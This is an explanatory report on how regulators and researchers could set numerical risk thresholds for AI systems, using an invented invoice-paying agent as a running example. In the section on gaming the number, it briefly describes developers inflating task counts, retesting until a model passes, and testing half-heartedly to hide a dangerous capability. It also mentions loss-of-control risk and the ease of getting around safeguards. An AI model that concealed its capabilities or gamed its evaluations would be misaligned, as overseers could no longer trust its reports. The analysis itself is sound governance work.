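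The code also concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Civil-society groups complained in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the third draft had reduced its coverage of fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material to voluntary measures in an appendix.

### The United States: risk tolerance and catastrophic harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear to achieve its aims. NIST's reason is that tolerance depends on the context and changes over time. The framework advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring, but they have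 to decide for themselves when a less obvious risk becomes unacceptable.

California and New York have passed binding laws for frontier AI. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include attacks with biological weapons and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight.

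These numbers measure severity, but the law sets no permitted probability. The word "material" could describe a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The definition also leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model contributed to 20 incidents in a year and each killed 40 people, 800 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold of 50.

California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and it can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes published promises more reliable, but it could also discourage strict ones, because a company is less likely to breach a vague threshold.

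The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This was a criterion for acceptable risk, but it was stated in words, without a number. New York later weakened the act to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't state a permitted probability either.

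| Document | Who sets the acceptable level? | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider, in practice | None for acceptable risk |
| Draft European standard | The provider | None for acceptable risk |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | None for acceptable risk |
| NIST framework | The organisation | None for acceptable risk |
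| California's SB 53 | The developer, through its own thresholds | Severity of harm only |

### Whether to leave the level open

Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a number. Article 9 covers lift doors, exam marking and border control, and one number could not suit them all. Medical-device regulators oversee a similarly wide range of products and also work without a common limit. A number in a statute would be slow to change, whereas a duty tied to the state of the art can become stricter as safeguards improve. Legislators also have little evidence so far about the risks they would be limiting, and companies might treat a number as permission to cause that much harm.

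These reasons count against a single permanent number for all AI, but much less against a level for one use. A regulator could limit how often exam-marking tools wrongly fail students without deciding anything about lift doors, and could revise the limit every few years.

Leaving the level open also has a drawback, because a provider that judges its own system gains from being lenient. Even an honest provider may be lenient, since a company that has spent years on a product will tend to find its remaining faults tolerable. Medical-device makers can face the same temptation, but for many devices an outside body reviews their reasoning. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that self-certification was the default in the Commission's AI proposal.

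Customers also can't compare products. Two exam-marking tools might each mark exams for 100,000 students a year, with one provider accepting a wrongful failure rate of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 1,000. If each tool just meets its own criterion, the first wrongly fails 1,000 students a year and the second 100, yet both providers can claim that their residual risk is acceptable under Article 9. A school could ask for the error rates, but the providers may have tested their tools on different scripts or defined a wrongful failure differently.

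An outside auditor could confirm that each provider set its criterion in advance and tested its tool properly. But the auditor would still need a stated level of acceptable risk to judge the result, as would the outside reviewers of a developer's risk report.

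## How a risk threshold for AI could be set

A risk threshold for AI can rest on four main grounds: the risks people already run, the risks they say they would tolerate, the balance of costs and benefits, and the consent of the people exposed. A hypothetical AI agent (a system that carries out tasks itself instead of only answering questions) that pays invoices for small firms helps to compare them. Now and then it pays a fraudster, and nobody can get the money back.

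### The risks people already run

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

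A firm's owner chooses to use the invoice agent, but the suppliers waiting for their money don't. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of a lost payment were acceptable for the owner, the limit for the suppliers would be only 1 in 100 million under Starr's ratio. The same mistake can hurt both, so a regulator would still have to decide whose limit applies.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that some regulators have looked at everyday risks such as driving, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. This may be why many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Copying gives much less guidance on large accidents, because those limits vary widely by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1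 in 100 billion.

Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. But people also run risks because they don't know about them or can't afford to avoid them, and in those cases their behaviour doesn't show that the risks are acceptable.

### What people say they would tolerate

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that existing risks are acceptable by asking people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They thought many existing risks were too high, although they would accept more risk from things they found more beneficial. The group was small and unrepresentative, but its answers cast doubt on Starr's assumption.

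In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people a similar question about an AI system. The answers implied that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of current traffic risk. A self-driving car could meet the criterion of positive risk balance, which requires only that it cause less harm than human drivers, and still fall short of both standards.

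However, stated preferences depend on how the question describes the harm. A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million sounds negligible, while 300 deaths a year in a country of 300 million sounds serious, though both describe the same risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that people's appetite for risk may change if the question is about quality of life instead of lives lost. Respondents also don't have to pay for the safety they ask for. Someone who wants the invoice agent to be 100 times as safe as a clerk might change her mind if this made it ten times as expensive.

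### Costs, benefits and the alternatives

Cost-benefit analysis considers costs explicitly, but Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had used it systematically to set a risk limit. Shipping regulators are an exception. They started with aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated its benefit to society per death, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships.

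Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth. Suppose a threshold allowed one death per $1 billion of revenue. An AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be allowed to cause 20 deaths a year, while a company that gave away an equally useful model would be allowed none. Koessler and colleagues also point out that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

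Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that, strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks alone. Each option comes with a risk, a cost and some benefits, and whether it is acceptable depends on the alternatives. The table compares three ways to pay invoices, using invented figures and assuming that a serious loss costs $100,000 on average.

| Option | Serious losses per million invoices | Running cost per invoice | Average loss per invoice | Total cost per invoice |
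|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 5 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| AI agent | 1 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| AI agent that holds unusual payments for a day | 0.2 | $0.55 | $0.02 | $0.57 |

If the only alternative to the agent is a clerk, its rate of one loss per million invoices is a good reason to use it. The same risk is hard to defend once the one-day hold is available, because firms could use the hold to avoid four-fifths of that risk and save money.

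Koessler and colleagues distinguish between defining a threshold and using it, which suggests how this argument could allow fixed limits even though the alternatives keep changing. Regulators should always consider benefits when they define a threshold, but they can treat it as fixed when they later apply it to a particular system. The threshold is then a record of an earlier comparison, and it becomes outdated when somebody finds a better option.

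Adding up costs and benefits also hides who gets them. The firms that use the agent save $2.90 an invoice, while some of the losses fall on suppliers who save nothing.

### Consent and fair distribution

*Acceptable Misalignment*, a 2026 preprint by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, makes fairness part of what "acceptable" means. It deals with robots that keep learning after their release, so that designers can't foresee everything they will do. The researchers argue that nobody can align such a robot perfectly with human values, and that even a closely aligned robot may do something unacceptable. They would therefore accept the remaining risk only under three conditions:

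- It is limited. There are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be undone.
- It is justified. Those responsible can defend it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- The judgement is open to change as new risks appear.

By this standard, a very small risk may be unacceptable if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. The invoice agent might meet the standard if the firms paid into a fund that compensated suppliers quickly. Van Lier and colleagues would also introduce robots gradually, first in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where several people can oversee them, and only later in homes.

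Actual consent is rarely possible for a widely used system. The agent's developer can't ask every supplier, and even if it could, one refusal could deprive thousands of firms of a useful product. Regulators can instead consult representatives or set stricter limits for people who have little choice. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

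Van Lier and colleagues ask for risks to be reduced "as far as reasonably possible" but don't offer a number. They leave the verdict to a group of experts and stakeholders, so two groups could reach different verdicts on the same robot. Their conditions are more useful for rejecting an unfair limit than for choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. To make that choice, a regulator can start from existing risks and adjust for people's stated preferences and the cost of safety.

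### Three proposals for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds now but rely mainly on capability thresholds, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. The risk threshold helps the company choose the capability threshold. The company first states how much risk is too much, then models how people could use an AI system to cause harm, and then works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit.

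Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It estimates that 20 groups a year would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help.

| What the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
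| Explain published methods | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Find mistakes in a plan | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Guide a novice through laboratory work | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The capability threshold belongs at the third level. A model that reaches it needs safeguards that prevent at least three-quarters of the added risk. But if the true chance of success is ten times the company's estimate, a model at the second level would already be at five times the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds a threshold might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further tests.

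Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want numbers to play a larger part where the data allow it. Their memo *Risk Tiers*, based on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by their chance of causing a given amount of harm, with required safeguards for each tier. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because people already report many attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where numbers would be too uncertain, as with loss of control over an AI system, the tiers would describe scenarios instead, or the system's abilities if scenarios would not work either.

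In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A working limit would also need to specify a time period, since a 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. The memo leaves open whether regulators should prescribe safeguards or let developers choose their own, as long as these bring the system into a lower risk tier. Letting developers choose rewards those who find cheaper safeguards, but it depends on knowing how well each safeguard works. For now, it therefore seems wiser to prescribe a few basic protections, such as security against theft of the model.

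Raman and colleagues cover the widest range of harms, including discrimination and mass unemployment as well as weapons. They call a risk "intolerable" when it could do severe harm to public safety, human rights or society. Most of their thresholds specify an ability or an outcome but no likelihood. For example, a model crosses the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. They offer templates that regulators could fill in with percentages, and they would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for better data.

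Raman and colleagues also recommend strict margins, with a threshold that takes effect at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". For a model that anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. They add that the choice of which trial figure to compare with the limit can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a trial finds that a model improves novices' success by 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14, and the limit is 10. The model passes if the rule uses the average and fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. They think an interval that overlaps the limit should lead to a larger trial.

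They describe intolerable risks as absolute, and see no benefit that could excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. This is plausible for an outcome such as a mass-casualty attack. It is harder to apply to a risk, because almost any capable model adds some tiny chance of such an attack, and deciding which efforts are "reasonable" still means weighing the burden they impose. Unless the rule states how likely the outcome must be, it either forbids nearly every capable model or depends on an unstated number.

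| Proposal | What the limit describes | How it affects a release |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm | Helps set capability thresholds; may also inform the decision directly |
| Caputo and colleagues | Likelihood and severity where measurable, otherwise scenarios or abilities | Places the system in a tier with required safeguards |
| Raman and colleagues | Mostly abilities and outcomes | Stops the release or triggers further safeguards, depending on the risk |

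### Who should choose the number

All three proposals would keep AI companies from setting society's limit alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference among specialists. It surveyed 166 of the 379 people invited in September and October 2024. The respondents came from government, business, universities and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

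| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They only mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59) to justify a level of risk, and they didn't support using the risks people accept in everyday activities (−0.02). The survey didn't offer consent or fair distribution as a justification. On average, the respondents were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically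 block a release (0.00).

These results come from a selected group, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The respondents valued advice from academic and research institutions most (1.43) and advice from the general public least (0.66), but they had a stake in the answer because many of them could expect to be invited onto the panels they favoured. Experts' technical knowledge is a good reason to ask them how likely a harm is, but it gives them much less authority over how much harm other people should bear.

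Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the threshold, because companies don't bear all the harm that their products cause. Their view is compatible with the survey if a panel publicly recommends a level and a regulator with a legal mandate adopts or rejects it and explains why. A panel alone might be unable to enforce its limit, and voters couldn't remove the panel.

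### A worked benchmark for the invoice agent

The following benchmark is invented, but it contains everything the definition of a risk benchmark requires.

| Part of the benchmark | Invented choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | A firm or supplier loses at least $50,000 and can't recover it within 90 days |
| Unit | One task, meaning one invoice from arrival to payment or rejection |
| Scope | Invoices that small firms in one country receive from businesses |
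| Limit | At most one such loss in a million tasks |
| Safety margin | Tenfold |
| Evidence | 95% confidence, from tests that an outside body runs on invoices typical of real use |

The limit is based on the existing risk from human clerks, which is five serious losses per million invoices in the earlier table. If people want an AI system to be about five times as safe as a human, as the survey on self-driving cars suggests, the limit becomes one serious loss per million invoices. At $100,000 per loss, that averages ten cents per invoice, far less than the agent saves.

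The tenfold margin means that tests must show a rate of no more than one in 10 million. It allows for errors that more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal, such as those that arise when fraudsters change their methods after the release. The 95% confidence level already accounts for chance in the test results.

By the 3/*n* rule, the tester needs about 30 million tasks without a serious loss. If each takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in three weeks. It would be harder to obtain 30 million realistic invoices and work out which payments would have led to a loss.

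#### Adding an independent safeguard

Suppose a bank runs a separate check that stops 99% of the agent's dangerous payments. The agent can then be allowed one dangerous payment in 100,000 tasks, because the check would miss only one in 100 of those payments, leaving one in 10 million tasks. To show that the agent meets this limit, the bank needs about 300,000 tasks without a dangerous payment. To support the 99% figure, the check must also stop all of about 300 dangerous payments in a test. Together these tests need about a hundredth as many trials as testing the whole system directly.

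Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a component that is worse than its limit, so the two tests together guarantee only about 90% confidence that both components are within their limits. Raising that to 95% takes roughly 370,000 tasks and 370 dangerous payments.

A more serious difficulty is obtaining the 300 dangerous payments. An agent that makes one dangerous payment per 100,000 tasks would have to run 30 million tasks to produce 300, which is the number of trials the tester hoped to avoid. The tester therefore has to invent the payments, and the smaller test can replace the larger one only if the invented payments are as hard to catch as the agent's own mistakes.

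#### When both protections fail together

As with an aircraft's two control channels, the calculation doesn't hold if the same cause can make both protections fail. If the agent and the bank's check use similar AI models, a well-forged invoice could fool both. Suppose the check misses every dangerous payment that results from such a shared cause and stops 99% of the others.

| Dangerous payments with a shared cause | Serious losses | Compared with the limit |
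|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million tasks | One-tenth |
| 5% | 1 in 1.7 million | About 60% |
| 9% | 1 in a million | Equal |
| 20% | 1 in 480,000 | About double |

If even one dangerous payment in eleven has a shared cause, the whole safety margin is gone. The 300 test payments would reveal the problem if they included enough forgeries of this kind, but a tester who hadn't thought to include them would see a perfect result. A check that works differently, such as a phone call to the supplier, might reduce the risk more than a second AI model with a better score.

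Raman and colleagues would go further and ignore safeguards when assessing some intolerable risks, because people can get around nearly all current safeguards. That seems too strict for invoices, where the bank controls the check and can fix it after a loss. It makes more sense for a model that anyone can download and modify.

#### When use grows

A constant rate allows total harm to grow with use. The last column shows how low the rate would have to be if a regulator also capped serious losses at 100 a year.

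| Invoices a year | Losses at one in a million | Rate that keeps losses at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Whether 1,000 losses a year would be worse than 100 depends on what the agent replaces. If clerks would otherwise have paid the same billion invoices, they would have caused 5,000 losses, so using the agent prevents 4,000. If the firms would not otherwise have handled those invoices, all 1,000 losses are additional. A yearly cap that ignored this difference could keep a safer system off the market.

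The cap is still useful as a warning, because a rate per task doesn't limit how much harm can happen at once. Suppose a faulty update causes one serious loss per 1,000 invoices for a single day. At 100 million invoices a year, there would be about 270 serious losses that day, more than the limit allows in two and a half years.

A cap for each company wouldn't limit the total either, since ten companies could each cause 100 losses. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, while most assessments cover one company at a time. A regulator could set a total for the industry and divide it among the companies. The narrower a limit's scope, the stricter it has to be to keep the total the same. For example, US rules for rocket launches once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast at a site to 30 in a million each, according to Koessler and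 colleagues. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

### A catastrophe that has never happened

The invoice benchmark works because losses happen often enough to be counted and are small enough to recover from. Neither condition holds for an event such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people.

The limit for a very large accident depends heavily on the formula used to set it. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that is deliberately stricter for large accidents. An accident that kills 10 × *N* people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 divided by *N*². For 1,000 deaths, *N* is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. Extending the rule to a million deaths, purely for illustration, gives a limit of 1 in a quadrillion. Dividing by *N* instead of *N*² would give 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times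 as lenient. The choice between the two formulas depends on how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones with the same total number of deaths, which no test of an AI system can settle.

Nor could anyone observe the rate. A developer would have to estimate the risk from a chain of events instead, as in this invented example with a limit of 1 in a million a year:

| Event | Best estimate | If each estimate is ten times too low |
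|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model this year | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| The model gives decisive help despite its safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The attack then succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The best estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the pessimistic one is 100 times the limit. If a developer reported only the best estimate, the system could seem to meet the same standard as the invoice agent, despite far weaker evidence.

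For this kind of harm, using a risk threshold indirectly, as Koessler and colleagues propose, is more defensible than using it as a pass mark. The limit can still show how strong the safeguards need to be, and testers can measure parts of the chain, such as how often the model gives help when skilled people try to trick it. Regulators can add rules that don't depend on the total, like aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Where plausible estimates fall on both sides of the limit, somebody has to decide whom the doubt should count against. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't by itself make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, which would count the doubt against the developer. That rule will sometimes hold back a model that was safe.

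### Gaming the number

A company with money at stake may look for ways to meet a limit without reducing the risk. The developer of the invoice agent could count each invoice as ten tasks (open the file, read the amount, check the supplier and so on). The agent's rate of losses per task would fall tenfold, but it would cause just as many losses. The developer could also repeat a test until the agent passed. An agent that makes a dangerous payment once in 100,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300,000 tasks without one. If the developer tests 20 slightly different versions with the same failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

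Clear rules can prevent both tricks. The benchmark sets the unit in advance, and the outside tester can register each test before running it and publish failures as well as successes. After release, the regulator can compare the test results with the losses banks report.

Estimates of rare catastrophes are easier to manipulate, because there may be no losses to compare them with. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. They also suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only how hard it is to obtain a virus can't easily adjust the answer to bring the total below the limit. However, the company may still choose which scenarios to include.

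Capability thresholds are open to gaming too, since a developer can test a model half-heartedly and report that it lacks a dangerous ability.

### A licence to harm up to the limit

Companies might also treat a limit of one loss per million tasks as permission to cause losses up to that rate. A developer whose agent caused one loss per two million tasks might see no reason to improve it, even if a five-cent safeguard would prevent most of those losses.

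The British ALARP rule avoids this, because companies have to keep reducing risk below the upper limit. The invoice agent's developer would have to add the one-day hold even though the agent already met the limit. The specialists Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported this arrangement for AI (0.90), with a lower threshold below which companies need do nothing more (0.91). Legislators could also make clear that meeting the limit is no defence against a compensation claim, so that each loss still costs the developer money.

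Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they release a system. If the limit were published, suppliers who think one loss in a million is too many could at least object to a specific figure.

### Who revises the number, and when

New evidence can change the estimate of a risk without changing how much risk is acceptable. If the invoice agent turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer should repair or withdraw it, and the regulator has no reason to change the limit. The regulator should revise the limit when the alternatives, the amount of use or people's views have changed.

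The regulator could make the decisions about the invoice agent, with advice from a public panel and data from developers and banks. The triggers below are invented.

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 20 serious losses in a year with 100 million invoices | The regulator re-examines the evidence and can restrict the agent |
| A major update, or a new way to deceive the agent | The developer repeats the tests; the limit stays the same |
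| Use doubles | The panel checks whether total losses call for a stricter rate |
| A cheap new safeguard becomes available | Developers must adopt it; the panel considers a stricter limit |
| Two years pass without a review | The panel reviews the limit, including the comparison with clerks |

The figure of 20 comes from the safety margin. An agent that met its target of one loss in 10 million tasks would cause about ten losses in 100 million, and would have about a 1 in 300 chance of causing 20 or more. Twenty losses would therefore give the regulator good evidence of a problem long before losses reached the 100 that the limit allows.

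Caputo and colleagues recommend similar reassessments after release, for example when a skilled new group of attackers appears or when new software makes an old model more capable. They also suggest that governments, which know more about hostile groups, should share what they learn with developers, who can't always see such changes themselves.

Revising the limit also gives companies an opportunity to lobby, especially when one has a finished product that narrowly fails the test. The regulator could therefore tighten the limit as soon as the evidence justified it, but loosen it only at a scheduled review, after public consultation, and never for a system that had already failed.

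## What a maturity model of AI safety practice would need

A regulator that compares a developer's risk estimate with a limit also needs to know whether it can trust the estimate. A maturity model, which defines ascending levels of how well an organisation carries out a practice, could help the regulator judge that.

Maturity models became well known through software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which contractors could reliably deliver working software, so it funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to develop a way to judge them. The resulting *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk and colleagues, 1993) has five levels. At the first, success depends on individual effort. At the second, managers track each project's cost and schedule. At the third, the whole organisation follows a documented process. At the fourth,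 it measures quality, and at the fifth, it uses those measurements to keep improving.

### Good practice and low risk

The levels in a maturity model describe how a company works, not how dangerous its products are. A disciplined firm that makes a new AI system for adjusting drug doses in intensive care would rate higher than a careless firm that makes an app for choosing wallpaper, even though the dosing system could do more harm.

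| | Disciplined firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year without safeguards | 10 | 0.001 |
| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | 99% | None |
| Expected deaths a year that remain | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The disciplined firm would score far higher on any maturity model, but its product carries 100 times as much residual risk. A hospital would be wrong to treat the firm's maturity as a measure of safety.

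Maturity is still useful evidence for the hospital, because the disciplined firm is more likely to have a sound basis for its figure of 0.1 and to notice if the true figure is higher. This matters most for a new system, which has no accident record to check the estimate against.

### The British rail regulator's five levels

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, applies a maturity model to safety management. Its *Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), known as RM3, describes five levels for each of 26 criteria, including leadership, staff competence, risk assessment, control of contractors and incident investigation. The right-hand column below illustrates the levels with an invented train company that maintains its own brakes.

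| Level | Brake maintenance |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Each mechanic decides what to check |
| 2. Managed | Each depot has a reliable routine, but the routines differ |
| 3. Standardised | Every depot follows the same routine, based on good practice |
| 4. Predictable | Managers track wear and act before it causes failures |
| 5. Excellence | The company also looks for better methods elsewhere and keeps improving |

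Assessors read documents, interview staff and observe the work, so a good manual is not enough if the mechanics ignore it. They also score each criterion separately, which lets a company with excellent training but poor incident investigations see where to improve.

RM3 doesn't set a permitted accident rate. Britain's ALARP rule applies separately, and a company with high RM3 scores could still break that rule at one dangerous level crossing.

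### Nuclear risk assessments: the decision determines the quality

US nuclear regulators set the required quality of a risk assessment according to the decision it supports. For example, a power company may ask to keep a backup generator out of service for two weeks instead of three days during repairs. The company supports its request with a probabilistic risk assessment, and the regulator has to decide whether the assessment is good enough for that decision.

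The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.200* (2009) relies on an engineering standard that sets detailed requirements for each part of a risk assessment. Many of these requirements have three grades, called capability categories.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Shows which systems matter most | Shows which significant components and human actions matter most | Does this for all contributors to risk |
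| Data | Generic data, adjusted for unusual features of the plant | The plant's own data for significant contributors | The plant's own data for all contributors, where available |
| Effect of unrealistic assumptions on the conclusions | Moderate | Small | Negligible |

The guide treats Category II as current good practice and expects it to be enough for most decisions. Some decisions need only Category I for certain requirements, while others may need Category III. Each requirement is graded separately, so an excellent model of pump failures can't make up for a crude model of generator failures when the decision concerns a generator. Independent reviewers check the work, and the company must resolve any faults they find or show that the faults don't affect the decision.

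Another guide, *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, covers how much additional risk is acceptable. It treats an increase in the chance of core damage of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small. To get permission, the power company has to show both that its estimate is good enough for the decision and that the estimated increase is small enough.

### Two maturity models for AI

Researchers have tried to write maturity models for AI. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns NIST's voluntary risk management framework into a questionnaire of 60 statements, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". For each statement, an evaluator rates the company low, medium or high on three things: how much of NIST's advice it covers, how robust its activities are, and how wide a range of people it consults.

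A low rating counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. The total gives a score from 1 to 5.

| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A company that runs thorough, well-funded fairness tests but consults almost nobody gets seven points, which gives it a score of 3, the same as a company that is middling in every respect. The evaluator can then average the scores by type of activity or by type of risk. High scores for policy and low scores for everything else might mean that the company has written policies but not carried them out.

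Dotan and colleagues tried the model in consultations and dry runs with easily reached start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts. They expected scores to vary widely between evaluators. They also warned that a company could score well and still do harm, because the model deliberately doesn't measure how successful the company's efforts are. Other researchers have since gone further, but one of Dotan and colleagues' criticisms of earlier models still applies. A start-up had told them that it carried out ethics checks without formal company-wide policies, and a model that starts with written policy would mark it down for the wrong reason.

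*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more demanding model for outside assessors. It divides the development and use of a system into five stages with 41 topics in all. The assessor rates each topic twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For the topic of responding to harm, the process rating depends on whether the team has considered what to do if the system causes harm, and the outcome rating depends on what it has put in place. An untested procedure for returning to an earlier version counts as basic, while an intermediate rating requires a tested procedure, automated monitoring and people with assigned roles.

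The lowest rating determines the overall grade. If 81 of the 82 ratings were industry-leading and one was lagging, the average would be 3.96 out of 4, but the system would fail to meet "baseline industry expectations". If the assessor can't get enough access to rate a topic, the whole system receives the grade for inadequate access.

An "outcome" in this model is usually something the team produced, such as a working alarm, and the model doesn't measure how many people the system harmed. Kim and colleagues also tested the model only lightly, by interviewing people who worked on or with two systems, a document-tagging tool that a company had already abandoned and a housing-assistance tool still in testing. They didn't collect the data, performance results or documents needed to rate outcomes, so they mainly tested the process half of the model.

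The interviews uncovered problems. A designer of the tagging tool described "building something that no one was asking for". Six experts in assessing or governing AI thought the approach was broadly sound, but one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assessment. None of this shows that systems with higher grades do less harm.

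### Scoring the developers' published frameworks

Neither of these models has been used to compare the leading AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, does compare them, but only on their published safety policies. It scores 12 companies against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A criterion scores 0% if the policy doesn't mention it and 100% if the policy meets it to the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

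The third column below gives each company's lowest score among the four areas, and the last gives its score for setting a risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Weakest area | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 7% |
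| xAI | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |

OpenAI's 16% for risk tolerance shows how the scoring works. The company scored 50% for describing its tolerance in words, 10% for partly quantifying it and 0% for giving both severity and probability as numbers. The average of these, 20%, counts for four-fifths of the risk-tolerance score. The other fifth is for the process of choosing a tolerance, where OpenAI scored 0%. All 12 companies scored 0% for giving both severity and probability as numbers.

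Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its area's score and so just under 9% of the total. A perfect score for stating and justifying its risk tolerance would have raised Anthropic's overall score from 34% to only about 42%. The separate score for risk tolerance is therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether a company has decided how much risk is acceptable.

The totals are low, but a company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median of 18%. Copying would raise scores most in governance, where the best provisions combined score 75% and the median is 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best provisions combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

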